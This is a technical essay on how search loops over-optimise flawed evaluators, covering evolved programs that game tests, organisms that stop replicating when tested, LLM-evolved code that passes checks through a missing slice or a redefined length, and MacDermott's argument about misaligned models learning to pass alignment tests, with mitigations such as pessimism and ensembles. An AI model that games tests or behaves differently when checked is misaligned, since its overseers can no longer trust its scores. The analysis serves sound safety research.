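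The other case is closer to modern program search. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, and its fitness function counts how many tests a program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with target files. After several generations, many clearly broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks whenever the files were missing, so the program's competitors got perfect scores too. A random edit can introduce such a deletion without any plan.

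Robert Feldt's attempt to evolve brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier is an example of extremal failure, in which a proxy breaks down outside its normal range. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle stop.

Even behaviour that resembles deceit can come from selection alone. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations from speeding up their replication. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.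 Ofria then varied the inputs, and some organisms evolved to use their speed-raising abilities only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. These behaviours evolved because the system deleted organisms that replicated quickly during the test, even though the organisms had no concept of a test.

The anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected show that a search can exploit a flawed fitness function even when the source of new candidates has no knowledge of it. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

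### Control predictors in molecular design

Krcah could discover the trick by watching his creatures move, but when the evaluator is a model trained to predict a molecule's activity, nobody can tell by looking at the molecule whether the model has overrated it. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) tested for such overrating with control predictors, which score the molecules but do not guide the search. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) reproduced the experiment and disputed its interpretation.

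The experiment randomly splits a set of molecules with known activity into two halves, then trains three predictors, each a random forest (a collection of decision trees). A predictor's score for a molecule is the share of its trees that classify the molecule as active.

| Predictor | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | First half | Guides the search |
| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | Detects quirks of one trained model |
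| Data control | Second half | Also detects quirks of the training data |

The three predictors perform about equally well, so an active molecule should score well on all of them. During the search, however, the optimised score kept rising, while both control scores ended much lower and sometimes fell.

Renz and colleagues ran the experiment with three search methods. A genetic algorithm randomly mutates and combines molecules and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A swarm method moves points through a latent space and decodes them into molecules, much like a search over a control interface. The third method repeatedly retrains a neural network on its own highest-scoring molecules. Only this last method changes the generator in response to the score, but it was not the only one to have the problem.

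Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches exploited features peculiar to the optimised predictor, but Langevin and colleagues found that the predictors already disagreed about ordinary molecules. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training, added close chemical variants until this set was ten times larger, and scored the molecules in it. For the protein EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimised scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. A search that picked such molecules would produce a gap between the two scores without finding anything unusual.

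To see whether this could explain the whole gap, Langevin and colleagues estimated the range of control scores that ordinary molecules with the same optimised scores would get. The control scores during the searches did not fall below that range, so they attribute the gap to the predictors, not the search algorithms. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, of which 40 to 140 were active, so three equally accurate predictors could easily give high scores to different molecules.

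The two explanations have much the same consequence for an outer loop. Selecting on one predictor's score favours the molecules that predictor overrates. If Langevin and colleagues are right, the failure is regressional, as in the example with normal errors, and requires even less of the search than Renz and colleagues supposed.

Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks in which the predictors agreed closely on held-out molecules. In one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. In the other, they used more trees and required each tree to base its decisions on larger groups of molecules. The large gap then disappeared, but some of the generated molecules were still poor drug candidates, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

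Control predictors can only reveal errors that differ between predictors. If all three do not account for stability, an unstable molecule can score well on all of them. They would still be useful for checking the JNK3 molecule that BOReFT's evaluator scored 0.940, because that score comes from a single trained model.

### Exploits in program search with language models

The changes a language model makes to a program are far from random, so it matters what information the model had. The clearest recent case is *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A language model stores data about every token of a long prompt in a cache. Poudel and colleagues used another model to evolve rules for choosing which tokens to drop to save memory. The evaluator measured how well the first model could still answer questions about the prompt.

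In two of four 500-step runs, the best rule scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the full cache. Both rules should have dropped 88% of the tokens in this test, but they dropped none.

The cause was a missing piece of code, `[-k:]`. A standard function rearranges the list of tokens so that the *k* most important come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those. Without it, the rule returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. After Poudel and colleagues restored the code, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0.

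This looks more like gaming by selection than by intent. The version of the model used does not reason before it answers, and leaving out a few characters is an ordinary slip. Poudel and colleagues describe a prompt containing the objective, the program to change, and three to five other programs chosen for high scores or variety. Their description mentions no numerical scores, although the choice of examples gave the model some indirect information about them. This does not prove that the model was unaware of the loophole, but a slip that the loop then rewarded is enough to explain the gaming.

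In a longer run, an exploit displaced real progress. By step 1,073, the search had found a working rule that scored 90.7. By step 1,264, a program with the same missing code had overtaken it with a score of 95.6, and the search did not retain the working rule. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the general danger that the loop keeps choosing an exploit with an inflated score as a parent, and its descendants spread through the population.

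Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which the evaluator was a language model. In ACES, a system for generating Python puzzles, one model receives a list of programming skills and writes a puzzle that should require them. A second model reads the code and labels the skills the puzzle actually needs. ACES is designed to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. In one test that started with only three puzzles, the first model wrote comments describing its code as requiring complex skills, even when the code was simple and unrelated to them. The second model copied those descriptions into its labels, so the collection appeared far more varied than it was.

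Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but the prompt they describe for the first model mentions the requested skills and no scores. A model asked for a puzzle about recursion may write a comment about recursion without aiming to fool a labeller. In the terms used for control interfaces, the requested target leaked into the measurement of the realised coordinates. The developers of ACES responded by showing the labeller only the code, not the description.

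The model sometimes has more information. One AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". AlphaEvolve's published sample prompt includes scores, so the model probably saw them in this case too. Redefining length is harder to explain as a slip than leaving out five characters, and knowledge of the evaluator may have helped the model do it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports unintentional reward hacking in another use of AlphaEvolve, where the prompts included high-performing programs as examples.

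*Vulcan* (2025) describes an exploit that may have begun as a bookkeeping error. A model wrote rules for managing a cache and had to declare how much extra memory each rule used per stored item. It consistently declared too little, so the rules exceeded their memory budget, and the evaluator scored them 3% to 5.1% better than a simple rule that discards the oldest item first. The model received error messages and some of the better earlier rules, which gave it at least indirect information about the scores, but it could have made the same mistake without that information.

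These cases suggest that withholding the score would leave many exploits available, because a forgotten line or an inaccurate comment can be enough to produce one. They do not show how much more often a model exploits an evaluator when it sees the scores, which would require comparing the same search with and without scores in the prompt.

### Why steering finds rare exploits sooner

Suppose that 0.1% of a generator's outputs exploit the evaluator, and that an exploit scores higher than any honest output. With n independent samples, the chance of at least one exploit is

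1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

| Samples | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

This is also the chance that best-of-n returns an exploit. Each new sample has the same 0.1% chance of being an exploit as the last, so resampling can improve the odds of finding one only by drawing more samples.

A control interface can change that rate. Suppose one in ten outputs is an exploit in a region covering 1% of the settings, and no exploits occur elsewhere. Random settings still give an exploit in 0.1% of outputs. But if the loop uses the scores to reach this region after 30 outputs, ten more outputs there have a 65% chance of including an exploit. The same total of 40 outputs from random settings would have only a 4% chance.

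The loop gets this head start only if outputs near the region score slightly better than outputs elsewhere. Otherwise, it takes about as long to find the first exploit as it would with random settings. Once it has found one, it can return to the same region, where the next 100 outputs will contain about ten exploits, compared with 0.1 on average in another 100 outputs from random settings.

The way the loop records scores can make such a region stand out more. Suppose honest outputs score 0.3 and exploits score 1.0. Outputs in the region then average 0.37, which a surrogate could easily miss. If the loop records only the best of eight outputs per request, as Materzok's loop does with its batches, a request in the region yields an exploit 57% of the time, and the average recorded score rises to about 0.70.

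*Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* similarly considers the harm from a flawed score relatively contained when chemists use the score only to rank finished molecules, and greater when it guides the generation of new ones.

A more effective search can also find exploits that weaker ones miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to play NetHack, a dungeon game, where its task was to find a character called the Oracle on a deep level. The agent instead stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. The reward function counted this as success, and recorded success in 40% of the agent's attempts. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this exploit. The researchers suspected that their agent explored rarer parts of the game because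 it received an additional reward based on a language model's judgement of progress. The score was not withheld in this case, because reinforcement learning used it to train the agent, but the exploit had also been available to the weaker searches.

### Do a few dials leave enough room for gaming?

A search that can adjust only three numbers might look fairly safe, because three seems too few to build an elaborate exploit. GenProg can change a program's code directly, whereas Materzok's outer loop can only request points on a map.

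The objection holds if exploits are equally rare at every setting. If 0.1% of outputs are exploits whatever the setting, steering finds them no faster than resampling. The objection also holds if the exploits lie outside the reachable region, so that no setting produces them with any useful frequency. In both cases, a long run may still include an exploit by chance.

Evidence from program search supports the idea that tighter limits help. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when a model could rewrite whole files instead of making limited edits. In one task, programs had to spread work evenly across a large language model's "experts", separate components that each handle part of the input. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of them. The account of this exploit does not make clear whether the model had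 seen its scores.

A small control interface does not necessarily limit the generator's edits, though. Materzok's loop sets only three numbers, but the generator writes a complete program at every setting. Limits on edits also have to be enforced. In Poudel and colleagues' long run, the code that lost five characters was marked as off limits, but the software that applied the model's edits did not check the markings.

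The objection fails when one of the dials controls something the evaluator wrongly rewards. In an invented example, a dial controls answer length, and a trained judge gives each answer its true value plus one point for every 100 words.

| Length in words | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6 |
| 300 | 6 | 9 |
| 500 | 5 | 10 |
| 700 | 2 | 9 |

The best answers have 300 words, but a loop that maximises the judge's score will settle on 500. The generator needs no information about the judge and only has to follow a request for longer answers. The loop can exploit the judge by changing the requested length alone.

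Evaluators used in molecular design have real flaws of this kind. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how adding long, flexible chains to a molecule can inflate its docking score, a computed estimate of how well it binds to a protein. The chains make more contact with the protein, but they also make the molecule harder to produce and less likely to pass through cell membranes. Turning up a dial that controlled chain length could raise the score in the same way.

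*Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization* (2018) reports a similar problem with a score that rewarded molecules for dissolving better in oil than in water and for being easy to synthesise. The optimiser added as many aromatic rings as it could, which greatly improved the solubility part of the score but damaged the synthesis part. It then attached many halogen atoms to repair the synthesis part. The scores rose about tenfold, but the molecules did not look realistic. This generator was trained on the score by reinforcement learning, but a search without such training could exploit the same flaw if its settings controlled the numbers of rings and halogens.

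For text, style could play the same role as length. Moving the request along Materzok's first story axis raised the measure of stock AI phrasing by about 20 to 30 points. If a judge gave higher scores to such phrasing, an outer loop could raise its scores by moving the request along that axis alone. Materzok did not run such a search.

Having few dials may even make this alignment more likely. The axes that principal component analysis picks out could plausibly be broad features such as length and style. If the judge's bias also varies with one of these features, the score will change smoothly along the dial, and a surrogate can learn that kind of pattern from a few measurements.

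## Does a test keep its meaning if it is used only for selection?

A search can exploit a flawed evaluator even when the generator never receives the score. There is still a strong argument for keeping a test out of training and using it only to choose between finished candidates. Matt MacDermott made this argument in March 2025 about tests for misaligned AI models, which don't pursue the goals their developers intend. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum post, continues the debate.

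In MacDermott's scenario, developers have a list of ideas for training an AI, and a random idea from the list yields an aligned model 10% of the time. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But for any misaligned model that fails the test, a small change to the weights would give a misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the training objective penalises the model for failing the test. The training algorithm can then avoid the penalty by making those small changes, so MacDermott expects the final model's chance of being aligned to stay at about 10%. He acknowledges that this is a guess, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training.

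Now suppose that they leave the test out of training and run it only on finished models. If a model fails, they discard it and train another from a new random idea. Of every 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. By Bayes' rule,

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Passing the same test now raises the probability that a model has the property being tested for from 10% to 50%. Developers need an average of 5.6 training runs to get a model that passes, because only 18% do.

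The benefit shrinks quickly if the test or the ideas are worse. In MacDermott's weaker case, 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Passing the test raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a chance of about 2%. Passing five such tests with independent errors would raise that chance to about 24%.

MacDermott also compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the same test, and a passer-by who speaks no French looks up the translation. A generator that is never shown its score is like the passers-by in the first case, who don't know about the test in advance.

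### When the outer loop changes the setting

The 50% figure assumes that the draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution, that the developers accept the first model that passes instead of looking for the highest scorer, and that they know the test's error rates for models of this kind.

A frozen generator at a fixed setting meets the first two conditions. BOReFT samples from the same distribution whenever it receives the same code, and Materzok's generator does so whenever it receives the same prompt. Bayes' rule then gives the share of good outputs among those that pass.

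But an outer loop keeps using the scores to select a new setting. In this invented example, there are three settings.

| Setting | Good outputs | Good outputs that pass | Bad outputs that pass | Overall pass rate | Good outputs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% | 86% |
| C | 2% | 90% | 60% | 61% | 3% |

A loop that receives only the pass rates will settle on C, where almost everything that passes is bad. If 99% of settings were like A and 1% like C, sampling from random settings until an output passed would give a good output about 48% of the time. Bayes' rule is correct in every row of the table, but the search causes harm by moving to a row where the test works badly.

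Without setting C, the same loop would choose B and do better than resampling at A. The result therefore depends on whether the loop can reach a setting that makes bad outputs pass. In MacDermott's scenario, training can always find such a setting because it can adjust every weight. An outer loop that adjusts three or 64 numbers has far fewer options, and none of them may make bad outputs pass.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes between selection from a fixed generator and adaptation that accumulates. A best-of-n call passes no information to the next call. In Materzok's system, however, the surrogate and any growing example library carry information from one query to the next, so the system as a whole adapts to the score.

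MacDermott concedes that ordinary validation isn't pure resampling, because developers use earlier validation scores to choose what to try next and usually want the highest score. He still considers it much closer to resampling than to training on the test, and points out that overfitting to validation sets has been a fairly small problem in practice. The Kaggle results support him where test sets are large, but the prompt searches on 16 items do not.

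### Accepting a pass or keeping the maximum

If draws are independent and the pass mark is fixed, a longer search does not make the accepted output worse. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned whether it is the first one trained or the fiftieth. A longer search can make the output worse if it keeps the highest scorer instead. Suppose the exploits from the earlier example, which are 0.1% of all outputs, are among the bad outputs that pass at setting A. They make up only about 0.6% of passing outputs, but best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time.

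An accuracy figure for outputs that pass a test therefore says little about the single top scorer that a loop like Materzok's returns.

### How well anyone knows the error rates

Even at a fixed setting, the share of passing outputs that are good is sensitive to the test's error rates. Suppose the developers check the test on 30 bad outputs and three pass. The estimated false-pass rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 5% or 15%. At setting A, two thirds of the passing outputs are good if the true rate is 5%, but only 40% are good if it is 15%.

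Error rates measured on ordinary outputs may also be wrong for selected ones. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, studied best-of-16 selection for an image generator. A vision-language model picked the image that seemed to match the prompt best, and people and two automatic judges compared the picks with single images from a version of the generator trained by reinforcement learning. People judged the picks correct 5.5 percentage points less often. One automatic judge, a vision-language model like the picker, accepted more of the picker's mistakes and found no difference. The other, an object detector similar to the one used as the training reward, found a gap about twice as large as people did.

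Measuring the error rates that matter requires labelling outputs from the settings that the search ends up using. Labelling outputs from random settings would have covered A in the table but missed C.

### When failures are correlated

A published reply to MacDermott points out that training runs are unlikely to be independent, because the same community produces all the ideas and they may all depend on the same facts about how hard alignment is.

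In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The test is the same as before, and the developers keep training until a model passes. Some model will eventually pass whether or not the ideas work, so resampling leaves the chance of ending with an aligned model at 10%.

The number of models that fail before one passes affects how likely the passing model is to be aligned. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is 10%, and if the first pass comes after two failures, the chance is about 1%. A developer who forgot the earlier failures would still put the chance at 50%.

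Samples from a frozen generator at one setting are independent, but nobody knows in advance what share of them is good. If the generator cannot solve a problem, sampling until something passes the test can only return a bad output that passed by mistake. A long run of failures suggests that few of the samples are good, so it should lower confidence in the output that finally passes.

### What training on the test could improve

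The reply's main objection is that training can change the share of aligned models as well as the test's accuracy. Bayes' rule in odds form separates the two:

odds of aligned after a pass = odds of aligned before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Training on a test will usually lower this ratio, because misaligned models learn to pass. But training may also raise the odds before the test, and training does better overall if those odds rise by a larger factor than the likelihood ratio falls. The table compares MacDermott's two cases with two invented ones.

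| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among those that pass | Average runs until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 10% | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| In training, every model learns to pass | 10% | 1 / 1 = 1 | 10% | 1 |
| In training, small benefit | 20% | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 27% | 1.5 |
| In training, large benefit | 40% | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 67% | 1.9 |

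In the last row, the likelihood ratio falls by a factor of three, but the odds of alignment before the test rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. A threefold rise, to 25% aligned, would have exactly offset the fall.

If the test stays out of training, a developer who can afford only one training run has an 18% chance of getting a model that passes. Cost is much less of a concern for an outer loop, because another sample from a generator is far cheaper than another training run.

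The reply also suggests that the timing of a test can matter. Early in training, a weak model may be unable to fake a property that a stronger one could fake easily. Training on the test at that stage might steer the model towards real alignment, even if the test is worthless by the end of training.

Training on a detector does not always ruin it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tests training on a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe remained useful after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but not after supervised fine-tuning. New probes trained afterwards could again detect toxicity accurately. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) obtained either honest or evasive models, depending on the detector's accuracy, how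 much the model explored during training, and how strongly training held it to its original behaviour.

MacDermott's 10% is therefore one possible outcome of training on a test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some proxies in training and reserving others for evaluation, arguing that a proxy is much more useful for evaluation if it was not used in training.

### Theory gives no general ranking

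A signal can be good for selection but poor for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse than a less accurate one when used for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas training also depends on their sizes.

Wahi compares selection with an idealised form of training in an exact example with five possible outputs.

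| Output | Probability | True reward | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward starts at 0.309. With the first evaluator, which overrates two rare outputs, best-of-n raises it to 0.680 at n = 8 but lowers it to about 0.10 by n = 1,000. The idealised training gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(λ × score), where a larger λ means stronger optimisation. Under this training, the average true reward peaks at 0.666 and falls to 0.398 at λ = 20, the largest value tried. Selection's lower final value doesn't show that it is more dangerous, since λ could be raised further too.

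The second evaluator overrates the most common output, so both methods lower the true reward from the start. Best-of-2 already reduces it to 0.179. Wahi also considers a restricted method, meant to resemble prompting, that can only shift probability along one fixed direction. Its final true reward is 0.603 with the first evaluator and 0.042 with the second. Restricting the search helps only if the restriction happens to keep it away from the evaluator's errors.

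### Experiments with the same reward model

A fair experiment would use the same evaluator for selection and training, apply equal optimisation pressure in both, and measure the intended goal separately. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as equal pressure. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and the evaluator overrates only one. Shifting probability towards one of the other outputs by 0.280 nats reduces the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15, while shifting it towards the overrated output by only 0.013 nats increases the average to 0.40.

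*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but then reached a higher peak gold score.

Among recent experiments, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) come closest to a matched test in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They optimised small Qwen and Llama models against the same proxy reward models in both ways, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 samples, they calculated what fraction of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In the table, 0 means all of the gain was real, 1 means none of it was, and a negative value means the gold score rose more than the proxy score.

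| Generator and reward model | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| Llama, Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Llama, Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Training wasted less of its gain than selection did in three of the four pairings. This is evidence against the idea that training on a score always corrupts it sooner than selection does, but the comparison probably favours training. KL divergence grows faster under reinforcement learning, so training was still at an early stage at 4 nats, when more of the gain tends to be real. In one Qwen run, the unbacked share rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Wang and colleagues also designed the comparison for a different question, whether reward models favour generators from their own model family.

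Training can go much further than selection. By the end, the trained models had moved 112 to 261 nats from their starting points, and the unbacked share was between 0.41 and 0.66. Best-of-n would need around 10⁴⁹ samples to reach even 112 nats. The models trained on the Llama reward model came to leave 67% and 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. In the pairing of Qwen with Qwen, formatting eventually accounted for about a third of the unbacked gain, whereas best-of-n showed no such effect. These results fit MacDermott's concern about training, but they come from far greater pressure than selection could apply.

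Other experiments show that training can raise the share of good outputs, as the reply to MacDermott supposes. Some of Bhatnagar's prompts specified where objects should be, such as one to the left of another. For only 52% of these prompts could a person find a correct image among eight from the original generator. A single image from the trained generator was correct for 92%. Across all prompts, the trained generator solved 20 that the original failed to solve in 128 attempts, and the original solved only half of those when given 1,024 attempts. However, the model that picked images was different from the model that supplied the training reward, so this experiment does not compare selection and training on the same signal.

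In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to correct its own factual errors, using probes to supply the reward, and then used the same probes to choose the best of 32 corrections. The complete system made the model 58% less likely to state falsehoods. Without best-of-32 selection, the improvement was slightly smaller, which suggests that the probes could still distinguish better corrections from worse ones after training. The paper did not compare training and selection at equal optimisation pressure.

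The experiments here don't settle whether a test keeps more of its meaning under selection than under training at the same optimisation pressure. None of them includes a search over a control interface, so the effect of such a search on the evaluator's reliability, compared with that of plain resampling or training, is still unmeasured.

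## What limits over-optimisation in an outer loop

A search can over-optimise a score even when the generator never sees it, so any limit has to come from how the loop searches, how it picks a winner, or how someone checks the result.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to stop the search while higher scores still mean better outputs. Aouad and colleagues derived a scaling law that suggests where that point lies. They recommend letting the KL divergence K grow in step with log(pM) and warn that a faster increase risks over-optimisation. Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt.

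For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1 when n is large, so it reaches log(pM) at n ≈ 2.7pM. With M = 300,000 comparisons and an assumed p of 0.01, K is 8 nats and n is about 8,000. But the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove is achievable depends on log(p√(2M)), which is only 2 nats here, or about 20 candidates. The theory is consistent with stopping anywhere between 20 and 8,000 candidates.

The experiments do not narrow this range, because they tested how high the true reward could rise with more comparisons, not whether log(pM) predicts where it peaks. Nobody knows p for a real evaluator either, and if p were ten times larger, it would allow about ten times as many candidates.

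Converting the budget into a number of queries is even harder, because the formula for K does not cover a loop that changes the generator's settings as it runs. An evaluator written as a program may also have no comparisons to count.

A cap on the proxy score avoids the need to measure divergence. An experimenter could have people judge outputs at several score levels, then stop the loop at the highest level where a higher score still meant a better output. This requires some human judgement and gives up any real improvement beyond the cap.

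### Narrowing the search box

If the evaluator's worst errors occur at extreme settings, tighter bounds on those settings keep the loop from reaching them. In the invented example of a judge that rewards length, the loop settles on 500-word answers although 300-word answers are best. A cap of 300 words would fix this, but a cap of 600 would have no effect, so whoever sets the bound needs some idea of where the judge goes wrong.

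Materzok's experiments give a rough idea of how much a narrower search box lowers scores. The wider box had 4.6 times the volume of the narrower. With a growing example library and scores recorded at realised coordinates, the wider box had a slightly better median score after 2,000 programs and the better top run (0.395 against 0.384).

The narrower bound may therefore lower the proxy score slightly, although it ended with the higher score when the loop recorded scores at the requested targets. The experiment didn't measure an intended goal, so it can't show whether the narrower bound would have protected one.

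### Pessimism about rare outputs

An evaluator can be accurate on a generator's typical outputs but badly wrong on rare ones, and best-of-n reaches rare outputs more often as n grows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues propose an algorithm that limits this risk without limiting the number of samples.

Let Q be the generator's own distribution of outputs, P the distribution after selection, and Δ the size of the evaluator's error on an output. Let ε be the root-mean-square error under Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

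E_P[Δ] = E_Q[(P/Q)·Δ] ≤ ε√C, where C = E_P[P/Q].

C is the *coverage coefficient*. If P picks evenly from a tenth of the generator's outputs, C is 10, and selection can raise the average error to at most 3.2ε. C rises sharply when selection makes a very rare output much more likely, whereas KL divergence may hardly change. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, raising the chance of an enormous error from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds only 0.0003 nats of divergence but increases C to about 100 million.

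The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, maximises the expected proxy score minus a penalty that grows with C. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty.

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give a candidate with score r the weight max{(r − c)/β, 0}, and choose the cut-off c so that the weights average 1.
3. Draw candidates again, accept each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

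The weights rise only linearly with the score, so no output can become more than roughly R/β times as likely as before, where R is the highest possible score. Extra samples make the cut-off more accurate and make it more likely that a sample is accepted, but they do not make the selection favour high scores more strongly.

Huang and colleagues prove that the result falls short of any comparison policy with coverage C by at most a constant times

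ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

This bound does not depend on N, so it does not get worse with more sampling. The matching bound for best-of-n contains a term ε√N. The following figures assume C = 10, ε = 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, and ignore constant factors. With the best choice of β, the pessimistic bound is about 0.09 for any sufficiently large N. If the comparison policy picks evenly from a tenth of the outputs, best-of-46 has a similar bound of 0.08. But at N = 8,192, the error term alone is 0.9, so the best-of-n bound guarantees almost nothing.

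This suggests that pessimism mainly protects against choosing N badly, which fits the experiments. Huang and colleagues compared pessimism with best-of-n at 8,192 samples, using one small language model, three sets of questions and four reward models. With the weakest reward model on school arithmetic, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unselected model, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism because it used the best β found for each case, while best-of-n used a fixed N.

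An outer loop could apply the method to each batch of candidates, but the guarantee requires the evaluator's average error on the generator's outputs at that setting to be small. A loop can move to a setting where the evaluator is wrong about ordinary outputs too. Lowering the surrogate's predictions where they are uncertain would not solve this, because the surrogate only estimates the proxy score.

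### Ensembles of reward models

An older precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores, taking the average or the lowest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*, both for reinforcement learning and for selecting the highest-scoring of several outputs. Ensembles over-optimised less than single models, and they did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained even then, because all the members made similar errors.

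A short calculation shows how much similar errors matter. Return to the example in which an output's goal value and the evaluator's error are independent normal variables, each with variance 1. If k evaluators have errors with variance 1 and any two have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

| Evaluators averaged | Correlation of errors | Error variance | Goal value of best-of-1,000 |
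|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.42 |

Selecting outputs with a perfect evaluator would give a score of 3.24. Using five evaluators with independent errors recovers most of the score lost to evaluator error, but if their errors are strongly correlated, even an unlimited number of evaluators recovers little of it.

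Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for every score. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists later methods that need less, such as several scoring heads on one shared model, or one model whose parameters are the average of several others'. It notes that single models can still inherit systematic biases.

### Selecting less sharply

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. If r_i is the proxy score of candidate i, then

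Pr(i) = e^(λr_i) / Σ_j e^(λr_j).

At λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance of being chosen, so the score has no effect. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this smoothing reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor.

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed, picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution D, ranked by proxy score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formula. Apart from an adjustment at the boundary, an output a in the top fraction has probability

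Q(a) = D(a)/q,

and every other output has probability zero.

The table applies both rules and the pessimistic weights to five invented candidates. In this example, the generator can produce only these five, each with equal probability. The evaluator scores the first four correctly and overrates the fifth.

| Candidate | Proxy score | True value | Best-of-5 | Soft, λ = 4 | Quantiliser, q = 0.4 | Pessimism, β = 0.24 |
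|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 17% |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| E | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
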